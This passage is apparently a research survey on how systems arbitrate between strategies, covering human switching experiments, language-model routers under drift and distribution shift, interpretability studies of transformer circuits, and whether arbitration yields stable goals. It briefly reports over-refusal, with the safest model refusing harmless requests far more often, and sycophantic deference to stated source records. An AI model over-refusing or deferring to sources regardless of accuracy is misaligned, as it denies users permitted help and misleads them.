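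In a second experiment, with 49 people, the colour of the digits indicated which combination applied. Participants began switching before the first failure, so they used cues as well as results. The best-fitting limit was three or four strategies in both experiments. To check that this limit didn't just reflect the task's three combinations, Collins and Koechlin gave 30 more people four returning combinations. The estimated limit was again 3.4, and people did no better with the returning combinations than with unfamiliar ones.

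Participants differed widely, which the average doesn't show. In the first two experiments, about a third of them could not recall the three combinations afterwards and had relearned each one from scratch. In the second experiment, these participants adapted faster than the others when a combination was new. In the model, they differed from the others only in how readily they accepted a new strategy. Creating strategies too readily therefore wastes old knowledge, but not creating them readily enough slows adaptation to new situations.

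The evidence about the brain is weaker. In Koechlin's theory, the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, monitors the alternative strategies. Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025), in *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex*, tried to inhibit its right side with a weak current in 42 people and found no change in how much the participants explored. Blood oxygen there didn't change either, so the current may have been too weak to test the theory.

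The threshold is also limited as an engineering rule. It is based on how well a strategy predicts outcomes, so the faulty controller that correctly predicts its own failures would easily pass it.

### When the controllers change

A router for language models may depend on controllers that another company can alter at any time. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes how providers update models behind the same interface without announcing it, and how they change prices. An update can also make a model better in one respect and worse in another, as in the example from *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) of a model that gets better at coding but becomes more verbose.

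Falling accuracy alone doesn't show whether the router has started to choose badly or a model has got worse. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* recommends replaying some of the same prompts through several models. A model that now fails on prompts it used to answer has changed. If all the models perform as before, the mix of incoming queries may have changed instead.

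*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures this for the whole system. Developers run a fixed set of requests through consecutive versions and count how often the type of outcome changes, for instance from answering to refusing. If it changes on 60 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 6%. This figure doesn't show whether the changes are improvements, and it doesn't count cases where a correct answer becomes a wrong one, so developers need to score correctness separately.

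Sometimes the arbiter causes the change. *Lodestar* (2026) describes a system that sends each request to the server it predicts will begin answering soonest. The predictor was fairly accurate on stored data, but once it controlled the routing, its forecasts became far too optimistic and it could no longer rank the servers. Sending requests to a server changes that server's load, which changes the delay being predicted. *Lodestar* therefore repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from the traffic it has just routed. Even recent records can mislead if they were collected under a different routing policy.

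### Language-model routers on unfamiliar questions

Several 2026 studies tested routers on unfamiliar questions by leaving whole groups of questions out of the training data. In *SeLMRoute* (2026), accuracy was lower on a dataset missing from training, however the queries were represented, and leaving out an entire subject area made routing even harder.

The size of the loss depends strongly on how unfamiliar the questions are. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) tested a router that reads an open language model's internal activity as it processes a question, before any model has answered. The router chose among nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For a mild shift, they trained it on science and engineering questions and tested it on humanities and social science questions from the same exam. For a severe shift, they excluded Humanity's Last Exam, a set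 of research-level problems, from the training data and tested the router on it.

| Shift | Accuracy with normal training | Accuracy after the shift | Loss in points | Loss of five other routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 88.90% | 88.15% | 0.74 | 0.40 to 5.68 |
| Severe | 44.33% | 32.90% | 11.43 | 6.37 to 26.20 |

Two other routers lost less under the mild shift than Varshney and colleagues' router, although they state that theirs lost the least. A small loss isn't always a sign of a good router. Nearest neighbours lost only 6.37 points under the severe shift, but its score was low throughout, falling from 29.80% to 23.43%. Varshney and colleagues' router was better than the others at predicting which questions a given model would get right. It scored 0.64 on the unfamiliar questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none of the others exceeded 0.56. Part of its loss under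 the mild shift may come from having less training data, since the comparison router trained on the full set.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, October 2026) identifies one cause. Many routers compare questions by their meaning. When Torti and colleagues removed a question's whole task family, such as grade-school mathematics, one other family supplied most of its 100 nearest neighbours, averaging 78% on one benchmark and 84% on another. But that family was rarely the one that best predicted which model would do well. The new questions resemble old ones in topic or format, and the resemblance doesn't help in choosing a model.

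Choosing by nearest neighbours therefore did slightly worse than always using the best single model. After subtracting a penalty for cost, its average scores on the two benchmarks were 0.6615 and 0.7529, against 0.6618 and 0.7575 for the single model. Representing each question by a language model's internal activity raised the nearest-neighbour scores to 0.7007 and 0.7731. The neighbours found this way more often shared the question's answer format, such as multiple choice. Keeping the old representation but requiring neighbours to match the format recovered most of the gain on one benchmark and only about a quarter on the other, so format explains only part of the improvement.

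Most of these gains came when the evaluation counted cost. When Torti and colleagues ignored cost, no router they tested beat the best single model on unfamiliar task families. To beat the best model, a router has to identify the questions that model gets wrong and another gets right. Lu and colleagues found that this is difficult even on familiar data. A router that saves money on unfamiliar questions may therefore be no more accurate than one good model.

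The conclusion can also depend on how researchers choose that single model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines this for safety routers, which send each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. Some evaluations compare the router with whichever model turns out to be safest on the test data, which nobody could know in advance. It is fairer to choose the model using training data, as Torti and colleagues did.

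Bhatti and Vaddina used 393 requests in seven categories, with 44 models, and tested on categories missing from training. The results were:

| Method | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Safest single model, chosen on test data | 0% |
| Router | 8.2% |
| Safest single model, chosen on training data | 11.3% |

The router appears to fail when compared with the first baseline but to succeed when compared with the last. Across different numbers of models, choosing the baseline with hindsight lowered the baseline's harm rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points when the categories were new, but by only 0.3 to 3.0 points when the researchers split the requests at random. With random splits, the router beat even the hindsight baseline.

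Most of the router's advantage on new categories came from sometimes picking a better single model, and little came from matching requests to models. In 82% to 91% of the sets of models tested, it sent every request in those categories to the same model that the fair baseline used.

*Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) uses meta-learning to train one router across many combinations of tasks and models. The router can then adapt to a new set of models from examples of how they behave, without changing its parameters. This should help when the developer can supply such examples. Like the networks trained on switching sources, the router still depends on which kinds of change its training included.

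### Which remedy fits which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Stale record, changed controllers | Adds noise and loses records that would be useful if an old context returned |
| Change detection | Sudden failure of a controller that used to work | Can miss gradual changes and doesn't identify a replacement |
| Abstention | No competent controller | Needs an absolute measure of competence and someone to take over |
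| Default controller | Misread context, no competent controller | The default may also be poor in the new context |
| Continued exploration | Changed controllers, especially ones that have improved | Uses apparently worse controllers on purpose |

Change detection can be faster and less noisy than forgetting. Suppose a controller normally fails on 10% of trips. The arbiter keeps a counter that rises by 1 after a failure, falls by 1 after a success and never goes below zero. When the counter reaches 4, the arbiter clears the controller's record. If the controller starts to fail every time, this happens within four trips. If the failure rate stays at 10%, the arbiter clears the record by mistake only about once in 9,200 trips. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) builds a more general detector on the fixed-share rule.

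To set a rule for abstaining, designers must decide how bad a failure is compared with a call for help. If a failed delivery counts as a loss of 1 and calling a person as a loss of 0.3, the robot should call whenever its best controller has less than a 70% chance of success. PROBE's threshold of one half does not depend on these losses, and a gate's weights cannot provide the probability of success. A cautious default can also lead to unnecessary refusals. In Bhatti and Vaddina's set of 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

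Exploration is the only remedy in the table that can reveal an improvement in a controller the arbiter has stopped using. Suppose A's loss stays at 0.1 while B's falls from 0.5 to 0. With γ = 0.9, B's average loss takes 16 trials to drop below A's. An arbiter that tries B on 1% of trips needs about 1,600 trips to run those trials, and one that tries it on 5% needs about 320.

Like UCB, ParetoBandit adds a bonus for uncertainty, and this bonus grows as old evidence fades. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 per round, a model that the router has stopped using loses half its evidence in 69 rounds, so the router eventually tries it again. The ParetoBandit paper recommends setting the forgetting rate and the size of the bonus together, because faster forgetting also makes the router explore more.

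## Whether trained networks arbitrate between strategies on their own

The navigation agents of Lan and colleagues developed specialised units for two strategies, but the researchers had built both types of action into the task and found no arbiter between them. It is harder to show that ordinary training can produce an arbiter that no designer asked for. A network that contains one should pass four tests:

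1. **Separability.** The network has at least two strategies, and researchers can disable one while leaving the other mostly intact.
2. **Context.** Each strategy's influence changes with the situation while the network's parameters stay fixed.
3. **Track record.** A strategy gains influence after predicting well and loses it after predicting badly.
4. **Intervention.** If researchers change the signal that sets the influence, behaviour changes accordingly.

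A network could pass the context test just by recognising a familiar carpet and switching to habit. To pass the track-record test, it must also respond to results. A trained gate passes only a weaker version of the track-record test, because its record stops changing when training ends.

The intervention test is necessary because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in small networks trained on nested brackets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a similar standard for claims about mechanisms, requiring an internal feature that predicts an ability, an *ablation* (switching a part off) that removes it, an intervention that restores it, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts when the ability appears.

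### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how transformers adapt to a new sequence without changing their parameters. In one of their three settings (the others were linear regression and classification), each training task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The researchers compared the networks' outputs with those of two ideal predictors. The *memorising predictor* has the colour mix of every training urn and calculates which urn the balls probably come from. The *generalising predictor* allows for any mix of colours and bases its prediction on the balls drawn so far.

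For a network trained on the 70% and 30% coins from earlier, the memorising predictor is the Bayesian average already described. After three heads, it gives the next toss a 67% chance of heads, and the generalising predictor gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. If a new coin lands heads 95 times in 100 tosses, the memorising predictor's estimate never goes above 70%, while the generalising predictor's reaches 94%.

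The transformers mostly behaved like one predictor or the other. Training on more tasks made them generalise more. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised at first and then gradually shifted to memorising. This is surprising, because memorising gives better predictions on the training tasks from the start.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so it is more complex, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. If M and G are the two predictors' outputs, the network's output is approximately

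wM + (1 − w)G, where w = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

and

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. C is the cost of its extra complexity:

C = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The researchers estimated the complexities K_M and K_G from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' outputs. The exponent is 1 − α because later training steps add less evidence than early ones.

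For example, if α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and C = 10, the memorising predictor's weight is 0.7% after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. If more tasks raise C to 20, the weight doesn't reach 50% until 40,000 steps. In the experiments, too, the time until memorising took over grew faster than the number of tasks.

With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, including under conditions not used for fitting. It explained 97% of the variance in linear regression and agreed with the networks 92% of the time in classification. In the urn setting, the rank correlation was 0.97. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

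### A weighted average without an arbiter

A close fit doesn't show that any part of the network computes w. For example, the generalising predictor's formula for coins, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), equals a weighted average of 50% and the observed share of heads. After three heads in three tosses, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the average is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 100% = 80%. But a program can get the same answer without any weights or separate strategies, by adding 1 to the heads, adding 2 to the tosses and dividing.

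Similarly, a transformer whose outputs fall between those of the two predictors may contain both predictors, or a single procedure that gives intermediate answers. Wurgaft and colleagues deliberately predicted the outputs without examining the network's parameters, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

The weight in their formula also doesn't depend on the sequence the network is currently predicting. Suppose both predictors start with a weight of 50%, and a new coin lands heads 19 times in 20 tosses. The generalising predictor assigns that sequence about 14 times the probability that the memorising predictor does, so an arbiter using Bayes' rule would cut the memorising predictor's weight to 7%. In the formula it stays at 50%. The formula therefore describes how training shaped the network rather than a choice the network makes during each sequence.

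The network could still make such choices. The researchers fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, on which the memorising predictor rarely does badly, so if the network shifted weight on unfamiliar tasks, this would not have affected the fit.

### Four strategies and their circuits

In April 2026, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the inside of a small transformer. It had two layers and predicted the next symbol in sequences of ten possible symbols. The current symbol determined the probabilities for the next one. Each training sequence used one of K fixed sets of such probabilities, called *chains*. The researchers identified four strategies:

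| Strategy | What it measures in the sequence | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each symbol appears | Uses those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | Which symbols have followed the current one | Uses those frequencies |
| 1-Mem | How often each symbol appears | Identifies the training chain and uses its stored probabilities |
| 2-Mem | Which symbols follow which | Identifies the training chain and uses its stored probabilities |

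The networks began with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, they switched abruptly to 2-Gen. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, they eventually moved from 2-Gen to 2-Mem with longer training. Above 7,000, 2-Gen appears to be permanent, though that figure is an extrapolation and a second method gave one nearer 5,000.

Gibson and colleagues looked for the parts behind each strategy by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. In 2-Gen, the first layer attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it. The second layer finds where that record matches the current symbol and reads off what came next. Researchers call this an *induction head*.

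In 2-Mem, the first layer encodes pairs of neighbouring symbols, and the second averages these codes into a *task vector*, a summary of which chain is probably in use. A final stage combines the task vector with the current symbol to make a prediction. Networks restricted to the traced circuits, with minor changes, kept much of their performance. This is much better evidence of distinct strategies than a match between a strategy's predictions and the network's outputs.

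### What selects the strategy

The selection takes place during training. Gibson and colleagues describe two competing circuits, a and b, with a gate ϑ:

prediction ≈ ϑ × (prediction of a) + (1 − ϑ) × (prediction of b)

A circuit's small early advantage can grow through the same feedback loop that occurs when a gate and its experts train together. The network may end up relying on the circuit that learns faster rather than the one that would eventually predict better.

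The researchers tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit learned. Slowing only the induction head roughly doubled the number of chains needed before 2-Gen appeared. Telling the network which chain was in use, which speeds up memorising, raised that number about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks from different random starting values with 94 chains, right at the threshold. Each network either developed 2-Gen early or had still not developed it after 50,000 steps.

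These experiments support a competition between circuits, but neither they nor the simplified transformer that the researchers built to study 2-Gen passes the context test. The gate ϑ is part of the explanation of the experiments, and no one has found it as a component in the network. The simplified transformer uses explicit weights to combine four paths through the network, but training sets those weights and they are then the same for every sequence.

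Some direct evidence also counts against an arbiter between these strategies. Networks that have ended up memorising predict badly on chains they haven't trained on, where 2-Gen would work well. Some had used 2-Gen earlier in training. A network that had kept both strategies and could weigh their results would return to 2-Gen when its stored chains failed.

However, every training sequence came from one of the K chains, so a network that memorised those chains well gained nothing from keeping a second strategy. These results therefore don't show that a transformer would fail to learn arbitration if its training rewarded it.

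### Weighing stored chains

2-Mem contains a structure closer to an arbiter, if each stored chain counts as a controller. The task vector appears to encode the probability of each chain given the sequence so far. As with the two coins, a chain that has predicted the sequence better gets a higher probability.

Gibson and colleagues also took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from a second chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain. The task vector therefore passes the context and intervention tests, and probably the track-record test.

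The evidence for separability is weaker. All the stored chains share the parameters of the final stage, and the experiments don't show that one chain can be removed without damaging the others. The researchers also swapped whole task vectors. If an arbiter mixes chains, a vector that weights two of them 60% and 40% should produce a prediction mixed in the same ratio.

### Subgoals inside a next-action predictor

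In December 2025, researchers at Google looked for strategies that last many steps. They trained sequence models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured cells in a set order. In one environment, the agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" controlled eight joints to cross a 4-by-4 grid with four colours. The training data contained observations and actions but no labels for the current subgoal, such as "go to red".

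The models nevertheless developed internal signals for subgoals. In a six-layer transformer trained on the grid, a linear readout identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onward. Guessing at random among eight colours would be right 12.5% of the time. Even an ideal observer would make some mistakes, because an agent's first steps toward red may also lead toward green.

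The researchers then added linear controllers to the middle of the model. Each controller multiplies the model's internal activity, e, by a matrix U and adds the result back, so e becomes e + Ue. They trained one controller for each subgoal, using the correct subgoals as labels. They could then make the model complete longer sequences of subgoals than it had trained on by switching between these controllers.

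Next, they added a *metacontroller* that had to discover the subgoals and the switching times without labels. It represents the current controller by a code z, which it updates at every step:

z(new) = β × (proposed code) + (1 − β) × z(old)

If β is 0.02, the metacontroller keeps 98% of the old code, and if β is close to 1, it replaces almost all of it. After training, β stayed near 0 most of the time and rose to nearly 1 when the agent changed subgoals. During this stage the metacontroller had access to the whole sequence, including the future, when proposing codes, but the switch used only past information.

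This worked only if the researchers froze the original model first. When they trained the model and the metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and then kept the same code. Option-critic had a similar problem when it used one option for the whole task.

The codes could redirect the ant, but not reliably. Activating a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. In another test, the ant had to go straight from one particular colour to another, an order that never occurred in its training. Activating the matching code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

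### Learning to choose the subgoals

The final experiment tested whether an agent could learn a new task by choosing codes instead of individual actions, a method the researchers call *internal reinforcement learning*. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that used future information with a policy that used only the past, and kept everything else fixed. The agent had to reach 12 cells in the right order in the grid task and four in the ant task. It received a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise.

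Ordinary reinforcement learning on individual actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the sequence at the start. At that rate, there is a 37% chance of no success at all in a million attempts. The table compares the methods over a million episodes:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | High success rate in both environments |
| Reinforcement learning on individual actions | Failed to learn |
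| CompILE, an earlier method for discovering subgoals | Failed to learn |
| Metacontroller trained together with the model | Success stayed near zero |
| Metacontroller forced to switch at every step | Some early success, but no further learning |

The forced-switching result suggests that useful codes aren't enough. An agent that keeps each code for many steps makes far fewer choices, so it can more easily learn which one led to the reward. In the ant task, it chooses about four subgoals instead of up to 500 sets of joint movements.

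The original model had learned to represent subgoals and could pursue them when a controller redirected it, but the researchers supplied the controllers, the switch and the policy that learned from reward. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ordinary prediction can produce reusable skills, but not that it can produce an arbiter. Choosing the next colour is also more like setting a goal, as a feudal "manager" does, than comparing the reliability of two controllers.

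The tasks were also very small and clearly structured around repeated subgoals. The researchers caution against reading too much into the approach's large advantage over other methods until someone tests it at a larger scale.

### Signals in language models

Larger networks may also contain control signals. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identified features that distinguish reasoning tasks from tasks that depend on memory. Changing these features affected how well the models reasoned. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that studying a model at one stage can't show whether the same direction plays this role after further training.

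*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) examines a similar conflict. A model reads "Paris is in England", is told whether to rely on that statement or on its own knowledge, and then has to say where Paris is. In a model trained on this task, the researchers found a signal in a single layer that determines which source the model follows. The same signal also worked in related models without that training. This is good evidence that the models pass the intervention test. But the model was told which source to use, so the result leaves the track-record test open.

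Language models respond to other sources' track records, at least when the prompt describes them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source more often as its stated past accuracy rose. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that a strong record instead of a poor one shifted three models' preferences toward the source's answer by 0.56 to 1.91 logits. If two answers were otherwise equally likely, that shift would raise the probability of the source's answer from 50% to between 64% and 87%. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description.

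But the adjustment can be badly wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on questions with four options. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its answer should have no effect, and an answer from a source that is always wrong should be treated as less likely. Both models shifted toward the source's answer in both cases. They also shifted more when the source was said to be right 1% of the time than when it was said to be right 5% of the time.

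These studies concern outside sources whose track records are written into the prompt. They don't show that a model keeps a record of how often its own strategies have worked, such as recalling an answer compared with reasoning it out.

### How the studies score

| Study | Separability | Context | Track record | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | In outputs only | Not shown within a sequence | During training only | Not tested |
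| Gibson and colleagues, four strategies | Yes, distinct circuits | No switch when stored chains fail | During training only | Only by changing how training proceeds |
| Gibson and colleagues, stored chains | Partly, in shared parameters | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Google's original model | Yes, for subgoals | Yes | Not tested | Yes, through added controllers |
| Hong and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
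| *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* | Partly | Yes, following instructions | Not tested | Yes |

None of the studies passes all four tests. The stored chains come closest, but they are better described as hypotheses within one strategy than as separate controllers. The studies most often fall short on the track record test. Several networks contain a signal that changes which skill or source they use, but the experiments don't show that past results set this signal.

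### An experiment that could settle it

A transformer can implement an arbiter in principle. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) proves that two layers are enough to run weighted majority, a close relative of Hedge, with any number of experts. The construction stores the logarithm of each expert's weight in an internal vector and updates it after every result. Researchers can look for this mechanism in a trained network, although training may find a different solution.

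A small change to Gibson and colleagues' setup would make arbitration worth learning. Half the training sequences could come from 64 fixed chains and half from chains that appear only once, with nothing to indicate which is which. Memorising would work best on sequences from the fixed chains and 2-Gen on the rest, so the best predictor would have to infer from each sequence which strategy to trust.

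Good predictions on both stored and new chains wouldn't be enough to show that a network arbitrates between two strategies, because a single circuit might treat "a new chain" as one more hypothesis. Researchers would first have to disable each circuit separately. Without the induction head, the network should fail on new chains but still predict the stored ones well, and without the task vector the reverse should happen.

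Researchers could then look for an internal signal that tracks the difference between the two strategies' past log losses, and change it directly. In the earlier coin example, after 19 heads in 20 tosses, the memorising predictor expects heads 70% of the time and the generalising predictor expects 91%. Lowering the memorising predictor's weight from 50% to 7% should raise the combined prediction from 80% to about 90%. A rise of about that size would be much stronger evidence than a rise alone.

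The experiment also has to distinguish a network that chooses strategies by their past results from one that only recognises a cue. In training, a marker at the start of a sequence could usually, but not always, indicate a new chain. In the test, the marker would be misleading. A network that relies only on the marker would keep using the wrong strategy, while one that relies on past results would switch as errors accumulate.

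Researchers could run a similar test on language models that already have a signal for choosing between a document and their own knowledge. They could ask a series of questions about a document and reveal the correct answer after each one. The document would be right nine times out of ten in half the runs, and the model's own knowledge would be right that often in the other half. The prompt would not tell the model which source to trust or describe how reliable each one is. The model would pass the test, which current studies have not settled, if the signal moved toward the source that had been right more often and resetting the signal reversed the change in behaviour.

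## Whether arbitration gives a learned system a stable decision structure

If an arbiter keeps picking the same controller in the same situation, its decisions look stable. But "stable" can mean three different things:

- *Stable selection*: the same controller wins whenever the same context returns.
- *Consistent behaviour*: the system acts alike in contexts that differ only in irrelevant ways.
- *Stable goals*: the outcomes that the system works toward stay the same.

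Suppose the delivery robot carries glassware. The arbiter chooses the habit for every trip in the old building and the planner for every trip in the new one, so selection is stable. The habit learned only from arrival times, so it takes ramps at full speed and breaks 5% of the parcels. The planner also penalises breakages, so it slows down on ramps and breaks 1%. The robot handles the same parcel differently in the two buildings. Now suppose the managers start to reward the number of deliveries and stop penalising breakages. The planner learns to drive fast too. The arbiter still chooses it for every trip in the new building, and the robot behaves more consistently than before, but its goal has changed.

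Consistent behaviour doesn't require stable selection either. If both controllers slowed the robot down to protect the parcels, the arbiter could choose between them at random without changing the robot's behaviour or goal.

### Habits, reflexes and weakness of will

*Akrasia*, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, explains it as a conflict between subsystems of the mind, which send competing "bids" to the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in selecting actions. Building on the model of Daw and colleagues, he suggests that a "meta-learning system" may track which subsystems predict best in each situation and give their bids extra weight. Such a system would be an arbiter, and "meta-learning" has its looser meaning here.

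Sotala uses this idea to explain why some habits are easier to change than others. If a new habit is clearly better, quick feedback confirms it and the old one soon loses its influence. If the benefits are remote or uncertain, the old habit persists. For example, someone who eats unhealthy food has enjoyed it every time but has only read about the harm. The goal-directed system can also support a new habit until that habit's own bids are strong enough to win. On this account, people fail to change because only one subsystem supports the change.

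In Sotala's model, a subsystem's bid carries more weight when the subsystem has been accurate and when the stakes are high. He calls subsystems that steer a person away from situations that once went badly "protectors", a term borrowed from a form of psychotherapy. Suppose a situation has a 2% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise brings a gain of 1. Avoiding it is sensible, although the protector's alarm is false 98% of the time. But avoidance also prevents the experiences that would show the danger has passed. Sotala bases the model on existing research and his own experience, and doesn't test the weighting in an experiment.

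Scott Alexander applies a similar idea to AI in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. He conjectures that training first produces reflexes and then a planner, which is initially worse than the reflexes at most things. The system needs a policy for when to use each, which will heavily favour the reflexes early on. With enough training the policy should shift toward the planner, though in some situations a reflex may still take precedence over the planner. Alexander expects single-minded AI systems eventually, but thinks weak-willed ones might come first. He offers this account as his best guess about how willpower works.

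### An argument with four premises

Together, the two proposals suggest a reason to expect stable selection in trained systems, though neither writer sets it out this way:

1. Training leaves a system with several controllers.
2. Something weights them by their past success.
3. The weights settle.
4. The settled weights carry over to new contexts.

Training may not leave a system with several controllers. A single procedure can produce outputs that look like a mixture of two, and training can erode a strategy that stops being useful. However, Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits inside one small transformer that formed without anyone designing them. Their finding shows that training can produce several controllers, but not that a weaker one survives for long.

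It is harder to show that a system weights its controllers by past success, because it may instead switch between them when it recognises a cue or, like Sotala's protectors, when the stakes are high. Training does weight controllers by success, since it strengthens whatever lowers the loss. But this supports only a weaker version of the premise, because the weights then reflect success during training and needn't respond to anything that happens afterwards. Researchers haven't yet found an arbiter that formed on its own and keeps a record of each controller's success while it runs.

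The weights also don't have to settle. They never do under the fixed-share rule, and they can keep shifting if the controllers keep improving, because the controllers' track records change. However, the gates in language models settle early, and developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. Even constant weights give stable selection only if one of them is close to 1. If an arbiter draws a controller at random with weights of 60% and 40%, two runs in the same context use different controllers 48% of the time, compared with 9.5% for weights of 95% and 5%.

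Settled weights can carry over when they shouldn't. Sotala gives the example of Eric, who learns to say yes to everything because disagreeing is unsafe in his childhood home. As an adult he takes on too much, but saying no still feels dangerous. He starts to avoid people who might ask him for something, and later develops exhaustion and depression, which give him an acceptable excuse. The arbiter keeps selecting the old response after the reason for it has gone, which is the stale-record failure described earlier. A better arbiter could carry over its updating rule instead of its weights, as the networks trained on switching sources do. But its weights would then change in the new context, so the improvement would come from giving up the stable selection that the argument predicts.

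The argument therefore supports stable selection mainly in contexts like those in training. It gives no reason to expect stable goals, because none of its premises is about the selected controller's goals.

### A planner that arrives late

Alexander's conjecture depends heavily on how the arbiter keeps its records. Suppose a reflex has succeeded on 70% of 10,000 trials when a planner first appears. The planner succeeds 50% of the time at first, improves steadily each time the arbiter uses it, and reaches 90% after 200 uses. Its record starts at 50%. Leaving out chance variation, the planner takes over after the following number of trials:

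| Arbiter | Trials until the planner takes over |
|---|---|
| Always uses the controller with the better average | Never |
| Tries the planner on 5% of trials and compares averages over all uses | About 4,000 |
| Tries the planner on 5% of trials and forgets old results (γ = 0.95) | About 2,400 |
| Runs and scores both on every trial, but compares total successes | About 35,000 |

Without exploration, the planner is used too rarely to improve, and its success rate stays at 50%. With exploration, its first 100 uses bring about 10 fewer successes than the reflex would have, but once fully trained, it brings 20 more in every 100 trials.

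The reflex's longer record is an obstacle only in the last row, where the planner starts 7,000 successes behind and eventually gains 0.2 per trial. An arbiter that compares averages treats 70% over 10,000 trials the same as 70% over 100, so too little practice is what holds the planner back. A trained gate falls somewhere between these cases because its scores are sums of past credit, but each success adds less as a controller's weight approaches 1.

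Exploration helps much less in rare contexts. Suppose the planner has reached 90% elsewhere, but the arbiter keeps a separate record for a context that makes up 1% of trials, and the planner's average there is still 50%. With γ = 0.95, the average passes 70% only after 14 more uses. At 5% exploration, those uses take about 28,000 trials. A system could therefore plan well in everyday situations and still fall back on reflexes in unusual ones, much as Alexander suggests.

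Some evidence suggests that language models explore too little, although it concerns choices between actions, not between controllers. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave three sizes of the Gemma 2 model 50 attempts to find the best of several buttons. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65% of them on average, even when they reasoned first, and largely stopped trying new ones after about ten steps. Reinforcement learning made the models explore more, but still not as well as they could have. These models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

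### Takeover, divided control or merger

The competition between a reflex and a planner can end in three ways:

| Outcome | When to expect it | Stable selection | Consistent behaviour | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner takes over | It gets enough practice in every context and is better in all of them | Yes, after the takeover | More likely, because one controller acts everywhere | The planner's goals replace the reflex's |
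| Control stays divided | Some contexts are rare, or each controller is better somewhere | Possible within each context | Only where the controllers act alike | May vary with the context |
| The controllers merge | The reflex learns to copy the planner, or training combines them into one policy | No longer applies | Likely in familiar situations | One set of goals, perhaps a compromise |

Controllers can begin to merge without any special mechanism. In Dromnelle and colleagues' robot, the habit system learned from the planner's choices, and in Sotala's model the goal-directed system trains new habits. Once the reflex proposes what the planner would have proposed, it hardly matters which of them is selected. But the reflex copies only the planner's past choices, so if someone moves the mailroom, their proposals will differ again until the reflex has had more practice.

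Divided control seems most likely in a system that faces many different situations, because rare contexts provide little evidence for changing the weights. Takeover is more plausible when one kind of task dominates training.

### Can someone exploit a divided system?

A system with divided control can lose money even if selection is stable. Suppose one controller prefers pepperoni pizza and decides at lunch, and another prefers mushroom and decides at dinner. A trader charges one cent to swap mushroom for pepperoni at lunch and one cent to swap back at dinner. The system loses two cents a day and ends each day with the pizza it started with.

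Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an arrangement that prevents such losses. A committee of two has to agree unanimously to any swap. One member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushroom, so the options have these values for the two members:

- plain cheese: 0 and 0
- pepperoni: 1 and 0
- mushroom: 0 and 1
- both toppings: 1 and 1

The committee accepts a swap only if at least one member gains and neither loses, so no series of accepted swaps can lead it back to where it started. It would refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member's value would fall from 1 to 0. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options.

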